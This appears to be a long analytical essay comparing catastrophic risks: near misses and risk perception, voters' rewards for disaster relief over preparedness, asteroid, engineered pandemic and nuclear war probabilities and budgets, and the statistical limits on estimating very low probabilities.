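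Feeling slightly safer after a near miss can be reasonable. Suppose a homeowner thinks her house is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 10% chance of damage in a hurricane, or weak, with a 30% chance. Her overall estimate of the chance of damage is 20%. If the house comes through a hurricane unharmed, the chance that it is sturdy rises to about 56%, and her estimate for the next hurricane falls to about 19%. But if the storm turns away before reaching the town, she learns nothing about the house.

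How a near miss affects risk-taking depends on how people interpret it. In research by Catherine Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which Schneier (2015) quotes in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this. Dillon explains in *Close encounters* that people are more likely to protect themselves when they have information about the harm an event nearly caused than when they experience a harmless escape. Dillon believes that near misses change how dangerous an event feels, while people judge it about as likely as before. If so, people could take fewer precautions after a narrow escape even if their probability estimate stays the same.

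These experiments separate dismissal of the risk from financial incentives better than sales records do, because researchers can vary the story of the earlier escape while keeping the costs and the odds the same. But the choices are mostly hypothetical, and evidence from real storms is less clear. de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 Florida residents while the hurricane was approaching in 2019, and interviewed 255 of them again months after it had missed the state. Those 255 worried less about flooding the second time, but presumably they would have anyway once the storm had passed, whether or not they thought they had been lucky.

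Dillon also describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm only slightly influenced their decisions to leave. A near miss doesn't always make people complacent, at least when the next warning comes soon.

### What voters reward

Most households can't build a levee, so they depend on governments for much of their protection against disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

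Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Increasing relief from $1 to $10 per person raised the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.77 percentage points, and it took about $27,000 of relief to gain one vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The comparison accounted for lasting differences between counties and national swings in each election, but other local changes could still have affected both spending and votes.

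Preparedness seems to have been a much better investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. The extra spending cost about $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Including later cycles raises the total to about $15 per dollar, assuming that flood defences lose 6% of their value to wear each year and that future savings are discounted at 4% a year.

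The 95% range for the total saving is roughly $3 to $27, counting only the statistical error in the 0.105%. The estimate is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra expect the next dollar spent to save less if governments fund the most urgent projects first. Even a saving of $3 would justify more preparedness, but the case against existing policy would be much weaker.

When Healy and Malhotra divided disaster relief spending by type, they found that voters rewarded only direct payments to individuals. Relief that benefited everyone, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes. Dismissing the risk can't explain this, since the disaster had already happened. Voters may prefer money they receive personally, or find it easier to notice. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward personal help before a disaster.

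Some evidence suggests that voters do value preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor from 2022, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. But people may well support it when asked and still give the government no credit for it at an election, especially if they never hear what the government did. In another survey, people with medium or high exposure to disasters were no more willing to back investment in preparedness than people with little exposure.

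Public support can also rise suddenly after a disaster elsewhere. The year after Katrina, 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, as did 67% in Los Angeles County, which would gain little directly. In New Orleans, 30% of residents in late 2006 named repairs to the levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities, but by mid-2008 only 2% of voters ranked hurricane protection first. Healy and Malhotra see this as fading concern. But some of the drop must come from the change in the question, and residents may also have noticed that repairs were under way.

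### When prevention works

Successful prevention can make a danger look exaggerated, because people see the cost of the precautions but no disaster. This effect is called the preparedness paradox. Suppose a river has a 5% chance of flooding a town each year, and a levee lowers this to 0.5%. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one flood is about 64% without the levee and about 10% with it. The protected town therefore has about a 90% chance of seeing no flood in that time, and its residents may wonder why they paid for the levee.

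People can check whether a flood barrier worked by looking at how high the river rose behind it. It is much harder to check a precaution against a disaster that has never happened, because people would see the same quiet period whether the precaution worked or was never needed. Critics of a precaution are therefore not necessarily ignoring evidence, and some precautions are unnecessary.

Project Impact, a federal programme of the late 1990s, shows how little credit governments can give prevention. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. The Bush administration cancelled it in February 2001, on the same day that an earthquake struck the Puget Sound area, where the programme later received some of the credit for limiting the damage. Voters may have valued it more. Relative to the previous election, the Democrats, who had introduced the programme, did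 1.9 percentage points better in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra caution that other differences between the counties could explain this, but the result suggests that preparedness may win votes when people can see it.

### Incentives to neglect a global catastrophe

Two legal scholars have tried to explain why governments neglect much larger risks. Richard Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) puts much of the blame on incentives, including politicians' short terms of office and the temptation for countries to let others pay. Jonathan Wiener's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) combines incentives with psychology. He argues that people struggle to imagine a disaster nobody remembers, that they become numb to very large numbers of victims, and that the law does too little to deter anyone from causing a catastrophe.

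Political incentives could lead governments to neglect rare disasters even if everyone agreed on the odds. A disaster with a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year has about a 0.4% chance of happening during a four-year term. A president who funds prevention faces the political downside immediately and will almost certainly leave office before the disaster happens. Healy and Malhotra found no sign that voters cared more about spending just before an election, or that they rewarded preparedness projects finished within a single term. That is evidence against some kinds of short-sightedness in voters, but politicians may still consider only their own terms.

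Free riding is a separate problem. Suppose a $10 billion programme would prevent $100 billion in expected losses worldwide, spread evenly across the population. A country with 4% of the world's people would gain $4 billion, so it wouldn't pay for the programme on its own, although the world would gain ten times the cost. Each country would also prefer that others pay, since it would be just as safe either way.

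Liability also gives companies too little reason to prevent very large harms. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a one in 10,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the courts can't take more than the company has, so its expected loss is only $100,000 a year. A safety measure that costs $1 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $50 million in expected harm each year but save the company only $50,000. If the accident would kill everyone, no one would be left to sue. The owners would still have their own lives to protect, but those are a tiny part of what is at stake.

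We can't tell from low spending on preventing extinction whether governments dismiss the risk or are responding to these incentives, because either would keep spending low. Researchers could learn more from cases in which attention changes but the incentives don't, as happened with Gallagher's television viewers. Wiener predicts that experts will worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, the reverse of the usual pattern for familiar dangers. Surveys could test this, but so far the result depends on the format of the question. The public's median estimate of the risk of extinction was close to the experts' in one format and far below it in the other.

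## Asteroid impact, engineered pandemics and nuclear war compared

Of asteroid impacts, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, asteroid impacts are almost certainly the least likely to kill a tenth of humanity this century. Yet they are the only one of the three with a dedicated search programme and a numerical target in American law. This probably has less to do with the odds than with how much one government can do alone about each threat.

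### How often asteroids hit

Astronomers estimate impact rates from craters, atmospheric explosions and the number of asteroids whose orbits pass near Earth's. The table lists rounded impact intervals beside the asteroid counts in the B612 Foundation's *2024 Asteroid Institute Annual Progress Report*.

| Diameter | Rough time between impacts | Number near Earth | Share tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
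| 19–44 m | 100 years | 2.5 million | 0.1% |
| 44–140 m | 1,000 years | 500,000 | 1% |
| 140 m–1 km | 20,000 years | 25,000 | 30% |
| Over 1 km | 600,000 years | 1,000 | 93% |

An asteroid at the bottom of this range exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people. The one that probably killed off the dinosaurs was about ten kilometres across.

Asteroids over one kilometre hit Earth on average once every 600,000 years, which means a chance of about one in 6,000 in an average century. But astronomers have found about 95% of them and know that none of those will hit in the next hundred years. The remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 5%, and is 5% of one in 6,000, or one in 120,000. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite this figure from the philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. The search lowered the estimate by showing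 that the asteroids it found won't hit in that period, which is not possible with a risk that depends on what people decide to do.

Most impacts of this size would probably not kill everyone. But ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note a proposal to treat even a 100-metre asteroid as a possible global catastrophe, because nobody knows how well modern societies would cope with the disruption. At 140 metres, the chance of an impact is about one in 200 in an average century, or one in 360 after subtracting the 45% of these asteroids that NASA thinks astronomers have found. NASA's figure is higher than the B612 Foundation's. The range in asteroid estimates therefore comes mostly from the choice of size rather than from disagreement about the rate.

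### The search and its budget

In 1995, the year after astronomers around the world watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, a House committee led an effort to have NASA find 90% of near-Earth objects at least one kilometre wide within ten years. NASA reached that goal, according to *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025). In 2005, Congress asked NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020. *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025) reports that NASA had found only 24% by September 2014 and 45% by April 2025.

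NASA missed the 2020 deadline because nobody had deployed telescopes sensitive enough to spot faint asteroids far from Earth (*Written Testimony of Prof. Amy Mainzer*, 2025). Mainzer, an astronomer, leads NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope that would detect dark asteroids by their heat. NASA expects to reach 90% within 10 to 12 years of launching it, compared with at least 30 years without it.

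Tight budgets have delayed the telescope. In 2022, Bloomberg Law's *Killer-Asteroid Search Hits Bump as Biden Team Urges NASA Delay* reported that the administration wanted to postpone the project. Funding constraints moved the planned launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised the estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. The schedule has since improved, and NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives a launch date of September 2027 at the earliest. On that schedule, NASA would meet its 2020 target between 2037 and 2039.

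The sums are small by the standards of national budgets. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304.2 million for planetary defence, less than a dollar per American, including $266.3 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope. Congress gave the telescope $300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. The programme that funds ground-based searches had $41 million in 2025, and in May of that year the planetary defence office had one full-time civil servant.

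Smaller asteroids still arrive without warning. In July 2019, astronomers discovered one at least 60 metres wide on the day it passed inside the Moon's orbit. They found another in 2020 only after it had gone by. If it had hit Earth, it could have levelled buildings more than 20 kilometres away.

NASA has also tested a way to prevent an impact by crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid to change its path. In September 2022, its DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos, a small asteroid that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. The method worked, but no such spacecraft is ready to launch. A small push is enough only if it comes years before the impact, so a dangerous asteroid has to be found early. In February 2026, The Washington Times reported a warning from NASA's planetary defence officer that thousands of asteroids large enough to destroy a city remain undiscovered.

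### The alarm over asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile spotted an asteroid about 60 metres wide. Monitoring centres soon calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. The estimated chance passed 1% in late January 2025, and the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official notification on 29 January (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, 2026). The chance peaked at 3.2%, according to *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025). Larger telescopes then made more observations, and by the end of February astronomers had ruled out an impact with Earth in 2032.

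Better observations first tripled the estimated risk and then removed it because they narrowed the range of paths the asteroid might take. Suppose early data show that the asteroid will pass somewhere within a stretch of space 100 Earths wide, and that Earth is inside that stretch. If every position is equally likely, the chance of a hit is 1%. More observations narrow the stretch to 30 Earths. If Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. When the stretch narrows again, Earth will probably fall outside it, and the chance will drop to zero.

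If the estimates are sound, about 97 of every 100 asteroids whose estimated chance of impact reaches 3% will miss, so a false alarm of this kind does not mean the forecast failed. Apophis, which is about 375 metres wide, also came close to 3% in 2004, until astronomers found earlier images of it in an archive and ruled out the most likely impact. After several such misses, people may wrongly conclude that the warnings mean little, as they sometimes do after near misses with hurricanes.

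When the asteroid 2024 YR4 faded from view in 2025, it still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon. The James Webb Space Telescope picked it up again in February 2026, and NASA (2026) now expects it to pass about 21,200 kilometres from the lunar surface. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) confirms the result. NASA also sees no significant risk to Earth from the asteroid over the next century.

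Officials acted on a 1% chance of impact because they had agreed on that threshold in advance. NASA must notify the White House, Congress and other agencies when any object more than ten metres wide has at least that chance of hitting Earth. No comparable rule obliges anyone to act when forecasters raise their estimate of the chance of nuclear war, and one would be hard to write because there is no agreed method for calculating that chance.

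### Why estimates for engineered pandemics differ so much

Natural pandemics have happened often enough to give a rough idea of their frequency. Joi (2024), in *Halving premature deaths by 2050 is within reach, says Lancet study*, reports an estimated 23% chance of another pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 within ten years, and 48% within 25. Both figures are consistent with a constant yearly chance of about 2.6%.

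No comparable record exists for pathogens engineered to be far worse than natural ones. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) used three methods to estimate the chance that such a pathogen would cause human extinction. They applied one method to both terrorism and war. The table converts their figures to a common form.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance in one year | Chance in 100 years |
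|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 46 |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | 1 in 62 million to 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Extrapolation from terrorism | 1 in 700,000 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Extrapolation from wars | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20,000 |

The first row comes from the informal Oxford survey, whose median estimate for engineered pandemics was 2% by 2100, 40 times the estimate for natural ones.

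The laboratory estimate starts from a risk assessment of research on dangerous pathogens, which put the yearly chance of an accident in the United States causing a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this range to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover other countries. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. They call that last number "somewhat arbitrary", and changing it to one in 100 would make the estimated risk 100 times higher.

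The terrorism estimate relies on a pattern in past chemical and biological attacks, in which attacks that kill ten times as many people are about three times as rare. The chance that an attack kills more than N people is about N^−0.5, which is about one in 70,000 when N is five billion. The estimate assumes one attack a year and a 10% chance that so many deaths would lead to extinction. Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the estimate about nine times lower, and lowering it to 0.4 makes it about nine times higher. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the historical data, in which the deadliest biological attack killed an estimated 30,000 people.

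Ord's estimate for the coming century is one in 30, and the lowest laboratory figure is one in 625,000. The published estimates therefore differ by a factor of about 20,000, far more than the 84-fold gap between experts and superforecasters in the forecasting tournament.

Much of the spread in estimates comes from what each method leaves out. Calculations from past attacks and accidents assume that the future will resemble the past, while people who give high estimates mostly worry that biotechnology will give many more people much greater destructive power. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their models don't include this and call them conservative for that reason. No pandemic has come close to causing human extinction, so there is also no evidence on how often a terrible one would, and more data on small attacks wouldn't resolve either uncertainty.

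### The Biological Weapons Convention and the Pandemic Agreement

The main legal barrier is the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors to catch violations like that of the Soviet Union, which helped create the convention but kept its weapons programme going until 1992. Negotiators spent years on a system of checks, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Members set up a working group in 2022 to consider the problem again.

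Compliance is harder to verify for biological weapons than for missiles. Scientists can use the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons, a laboratory is easy to hide, and companies don't want foreign inspectors to see their trade secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention also has little money. In 2020, Ord put its annual budget at $1.4 million, less than a two-hundredth of what NASA requested for planetary defence. That comparison is a little unfair, because countries spend far more on disease surveillance, vaccines and hospitals, which would also help in an engineered pandemic.

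In response to Covid-19, the members of the World Health Organization adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 on prevention, preparedness and fairer access to vaccines. They left the most contentious question, how countries will share pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them, to a later annex. The agreement can take effect only after members adopt the annex and 60 countries ratify both. It would help contain an outbreak of any origin, but does little to stop anyone from creating a pathogen.

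### An expert commission ranks the threats

In October 2026, a commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* named 17 major threats to health this century. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) reports that the commission singled out two for their "extinction potential": nuclear conflict followed by famine, and the malicious use of AI, including to create biological weapons. Natural pandemics were among the other 15, along with obesity, smoking and air pollution. The commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely to matter before 2100. It also left out "mirror life", synthetic organisms with reversed molecular structures, because nobody has made any and it is too early to estimate the harm.

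Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, explains that the commission relied on the 2022 forecasting tournament. Its figures of 0.4% and 3% for extinction from AI are the tournament's medians for superforecasters and specialists, respectively. The commission had no new evidence about the probability of extinction, so its figures don't independently support the tournament's estimates.

Its other measure helps explain why health officials might reasonably worry more about familiar problems. The commission compared the best and worst plausible futures for each threat in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), or years of healthy life lost. The difference for obesity was 23.1 billion. If a nuclear war killed five billion people and each lost 40 healthy years, the total would be 200 billion DALYs, but a 1% chance of such a war amounts to an expected loss of only 2 billion. The chance would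 have to be almost 12% to match obesity. This comparison is rough and leaves out people who would never be born, but someone who accepts it can put obesity first without dismissing nuclear war.

Other experts included near-Earth asteroids as well as nuclear weapons in a December 2025 report on global catastrophic risks, according to the Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report*.

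### False alarms and the chance of nuclear war

Nuclear war has no natural rate of occurrence, but there have been several narrow escapes. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In November 1979, a training scenario running on the computers of the North American air defence command looked like a massive Soviet attack. The following June, a faulty computer chip produced another false warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the warning was false. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket from Norway, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear response.

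The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show that warning systems fail, but they don't give a probability of war. Each time, officers checked other sensors and found no missiles, which is how the system is meant to work. Nobody knows what fraction of false alarms would get past those checks. A false alarm during a crisis would be far more dangerous than one on a quiet day.

One way to get a number is to break the path to war into steps. The Stanford engineer Martin Hellman did this in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008) for crises like the one over Cuba. His figures imply about one such crisis every 50 years, or a 2% chance each year. He put the chance that a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon at between 10% and 50%, and gave the same range for the chance that this would escalate to full-scale war. Multiplying the low figures gives

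0.02 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002,

or 0.02% a year. The high figures give 0.5%. Over a century, that is a range from about 2% to 39%.

The method makes it easy to see where people disagree, but every step is uncertain, because the rate of crises rests on a single case and the other two numbers are judgements. The calculation also leaves out wars that begin in other ways, such as an accident outside a crisis, so the true total could be higher. The tournament's medians for a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, 4% and 8%, equal about 0.05% and 0.1% a year. Both are within Hellman's range, but this is a weak check because the top of that range is 25 times the bottom.

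### How bad a nuclear war would be

The number of deaths in a nuclear war depends heavily on whether it would cause a nuclear winter. Rain would wash soot from burning cities out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that rose above the weather could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a study by Xia and colleagues, who estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Most would starve, many of them in countries that had taken no part in the war.

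Reisner and colleagues predicted much less soot and a milder effect. The dispute is mainly about how much material would burn and how high the smoke would rise. Critics of the milder result argue that the modelled area had too little fuel for a firestorm. Researchers can't test either prediction directly, though large forest fires provide some evidence about how smoke rises.

The severity of a nuclear winter matters for planning even if the probability of war stays the same. If a severe one is possible, countries far from any target have reason to store food and work out how to grow crops in the cold. Those measures would also help after a large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption. Even if the milder estimate is right, a full-scale war would kill an enormous number of people through blasts, fires and fallout.

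### Arms control after New START

The Cuban crisis changed policy fairly quickly. In 1963, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty that banned most nuclear tests. The largest cuts in weapons came much later, as the Cold War ended. The world's stockpile fell from a peak of more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500 in the count that ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite. Russia and the United States hold nearly 90% of the remaining warheads.

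New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026 without a successor. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and exchanges of data. Inspections had already stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Without the treaty, each country knows less about the other's forces. Neither has to build more weapons as a result, but planners tend to prepare for the worst when they are unsure what a rival has.

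Spending on preventing nuclear war is harder to measure than spending on asteroid telescopes, because people disagree about what counts as prevention. The Congressional Budget Office projected that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, about $95 billion a year. Supporters of deterrence would count most of this as prevention, while critics would say it funds the weapons that create the danger.

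### Whether preparedness follows probability

The estimates in this table refer to different outcomes, so they shouldn't be compared directly.

| | Asteroid impact | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of estimates | Counts of asteroids and past impacts | Surveys, laboratory risks, extrapolation | Past crises, judgement about escalation |
| Chance over a century | 1 in 120,000 (over 1 km wide) | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 30 (extinction) | 2% to 39% (full-scale war) |
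| Spending | About $300 million a year by NASA | $1.4 million a year for the weapons convention; health spending also helps | About $95 billion a year on US forces, if deterrence counts |
| Prevention | Search, and one successful deflection test | A ban without inspectors | Deterrence, hotlines, few remaining treaties |
| Help in surviving it | Warning, evacuation, food stocks | Surveillance, vaccines, health systems | Shelters, food stocks |
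| What changed policy | Comet impact on Jupiter (probably), missed targets, audits | Covid-19, mainly for natural outbreaks | Cuban crisis, end of the Cold War |

The tournament allows a fairer comparison because it used the same definition of catastrophe for every cause. The superforecasters' median estimates were 0.05% for asteroids and other non-human causes, 1.8% for pathogens and 4% for nuclear weapons, so prioritizing preparedness by probability would put asteroids last.

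Ranking the risks by expected deaths gives the same order. If any asteroid over one kilometre wide would kill all eight billion people, which is surely too pessimistic, a one in 120,000 chance of an impact over a century means about 670 expected deaths a year. A 0.05% yearly chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills 800 million people, the tournament's minimum toll, means 400,000. The nuclear figure is about 600 times higher, even though the assumptions make asteroids look worse by comparison.

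The mismatch between spending and risk is better evidence of missing programmes elsewhere than of NASA spending too much on asteroids. The telescope is cheap and will almost certainly find more asteroids, whereas it may be unclear how to spend more money on reducing the risk of nuclear war.

Measurability must be part of the explanation. Congress could ask NASA to find 90% of asteroids above a certain size, and auditors could later report that it had found 45%. There is no equivalent percentage for engineered pandemics. But warheads can be counted too, which helped negotiators write treaties but did not guarantee that the treaties would last. Even with a measurable target, the asteroid search did not get enough money to meet its 2020 deadline.

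A visible solution also helps. DART can't explain why the search for asteroids began, since it came 27 years after the first mandate, but astronomers already knew how to find asteroids, and finding them was useful in itself. Supervolcanoes suggest that an absence of opponents is not enough, since they have no political supporters or hostile government behind them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that eruptions on the scale of Toba, 74,000 years ago, happen once every 60,000 to six million years, which could make them more frequent than impacts by kilometre-wide asteroids. Geologists monitor volcanoes, but nobody knows how to stop such an eruption, and no country has a prevention programme on the scale of NASA's asteroid work.

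Asteroid defence is popular as well as uncontroversial. In a 2023 Pew Research Center poll reported by The Space Review, 60% of Americans said monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, while only 12% said the same of sending people to the Moon. The telescope was still delayed, perhaps because few voters would choose a president because of it. The lack of opponents makes a programme easy to start and also fairly easy to postpone.

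The lack of an adversary seems to me to explain the contrast with nuclear war better than the polls do. An asteroid doesn't react to being tracked. One country can pay for the search and get the full benefit whatever Russia or China does, and at less than a dollar per person, it has little reason to wait for others to contribute. A country that gives up nuclear weapons or opens its laboratories to inspectors has to consider what its rivals will do next. Three hazards are too few to measure how much each explanation contributes, but none of the explanations requires officials to believe that an asteroid is the most likely disaster.

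## How low a probability the evidence can support

Anyone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million must be relying on a very long record without one, or on an argument that it can't easily happen. A record of n years without a catastrophe can support a yearly estimate of roughly one in n, but not a much lower one. An argument can support a far lower estimate, but only if the chance of a serious mistake in it is also small.

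### Eighty-one years without a nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Suppose the yearly chance of a nuclear war, p, has been the same in each of the 81 years since then. The chance of no nuclear war in all that time is (1 − p)⁸¹, which is 5% when p is about 3.6% and less than 5% when p is higher.

Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation, called the rule of three. After n years without an event, the 95% upper limit on its yearly chance is about 3/n, which here is 3/81, or 3.7%. (The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996.)

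This limit is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, so a best guess should be lower. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for making such a guess. It treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely at first, then adjusts for the record. After n years without an event, the chance of one next year is 1/(n + 2), here 1/83, or 1.2%. The same reasoning gives a 55% chance of at least one nuclear war in the next hundred years.

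Most forecasters give much lower figures. Laplace's starting point implies a 50% chance of war in the first year, and someone who starts with a lower probability would end with a lower estimate. The record does little to show which of the serious estimates is right, because a long period without war was likely under most of them.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
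| 0.02% (Hellman's low figure) | 98% |
| 0.1% (about the tournament experts' median) | 92% |
| 0.5% (Hellman's high figure) | 67% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3.6% | 5% |

Someone who thought in 1945 that annual probabilities of 0.02% and 0.5% were equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about three to two. Waiting would bring the upper limit down to one in a million only after about three million quiet years.

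Both rules also assume that the risk stays constant. Only one country had nuclear weapons in 1945, and the danger of nuclear war has risen and fallen since. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) quotes President Kennedy's view that the odds of war in the Cuban crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If he was right, that crisis alone added 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points to the average yearly risk since 1945. The rule of three still gives an upper limit on the average risk over the period, but next year's risk could be well above or below that average.

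### Two hundred thousand years of survival

Natural hazards have a much longer record. If the yearly rate of extinction is μ, the chance that a species survives for t years is e^(−μt). Snyder-Beattie and colleagues applied this formula to *Homo sapiens*, which has existed for at least 200,000 years, to find which rates would make surviving that long implausible. If the yearly chance of extinction were 1 in 87,000, surviving for 200,000 years would be a tenth as likely as with a negligible risk. At 1 in 14,000, it would be about a millionth as likely. The rule of three gives a limit of 1 in 67,000, which is between these two rates.

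Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the annual figure from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 over a century. The method covers every natural hazard at once, including any that nobody has identified.

Other evidence fits these limits. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and the fossil record contains only about one mass extinction every 30 million years. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, a rate that would exceed the 1 in 87,000 limit if each one killed everybody. But humans survived the eruption of Toba, one of the largest of the past two million years.

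The bound applies only to hazards that have not become more dangerous. Nuclear weapons have existed for less than a two-thousandth of the history of *Homo sapiens*. Even if they now had a 1% chance of causing human extinction each year, the record before 1945 would be the same. The long record therefore places no limit on the danger from nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or technologies not yet built.

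The bound is still somewhat useful for natural hazards that modern life makes worse. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that the yearly chance of a natural disease causing extinction could exceed 1 in 1,000 only if modern conditions such as air travel had raised the risk at least 14-fold. The stricter limit based on the genus *Homo* would require an 870-fold increase. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the bound doesn't account for how old hazards interact with the weak points of modern civilisation. For example, a government could mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

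### Why averages from short records mislead

Averages work well for deaths in car accidents, because next year's total won't be a hundred times this year's. Epidemics have fat tails, so a few enormous ones cause most of the deaths, and a short record will probably miss them.

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists death tolls for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median was 76,000 deaths, but the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza account for about three-quarters of the deaths. The ten epidemics that began between 1970 and 2018 killed an average of about 42,000 people each, not counting HIV, which the list dates from 1920. Covid-19 killed about 85 times that average in 72 weeks, by the count in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues,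 2021).

Cirillo and Taleb conclude that the largest epidemics follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an epidemic rarer by a fixed factor, which they estimate at about four. Epidemics ten times as deadly are therefore a quarter as common, so each tenfold step adds more than twice as much to the average death toll as the one before. With no upper limit on deaths, the average would be infinite. But an epidemic can't kill more people than there are in the world, and after allowing for that limit, Cirillo and Taleb put the true average at 7 million deaths rather than 4.9 million. Historical death tolls are unreliable, but the pattern held when they randomly changed every figure by up to 20% or left out as many as seven epidemics.

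Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, replied that another curve, the log-normal, could explain the same data equally well. The log-normal also has a long tail, but its average is finite. A power law was adequate for the 21 epidemics that killed more than 350,000 people, but the log-normal did significantly better once Corral included the smaller ones. Seventy-two epidemics are too few to show which curve is right. With either curve, though, the average of the recorded deaths is misleading. Even if we cap deaths at the world's population, Corral's fitted curve has an average of about 14 million, nearly three times the recorded average.

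The frequency of epidemics can also change. Marani and colleagues studied 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945 and found that the number per year varied ninefold, so they let the frequency change but kept the pattern of severity fixed. By this method, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was a once-in-91-years event at the time and is a once-in-400-years event now. A standard method that assumes a constant rate gives 235 years for both periods, which understates the risk in 1918 and overstates it now. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which Marani and colleagues think possible within decades, the interval would fall to 127 years.

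In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues went further and estimated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity should now happen at least once every 12,000 years on average. They got this estimate by extending the curve far beyond any epidemic in their data. Corral's result is a good reason for caution, because two curves can fit the same past epidemics and still give different probabilities for much larger ones.

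### When the safety argument might be wrong

A scientific report may put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, far below anything a historical record could support. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

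P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A),

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The report provides P(X|A), but what matters for a decision is P(X).

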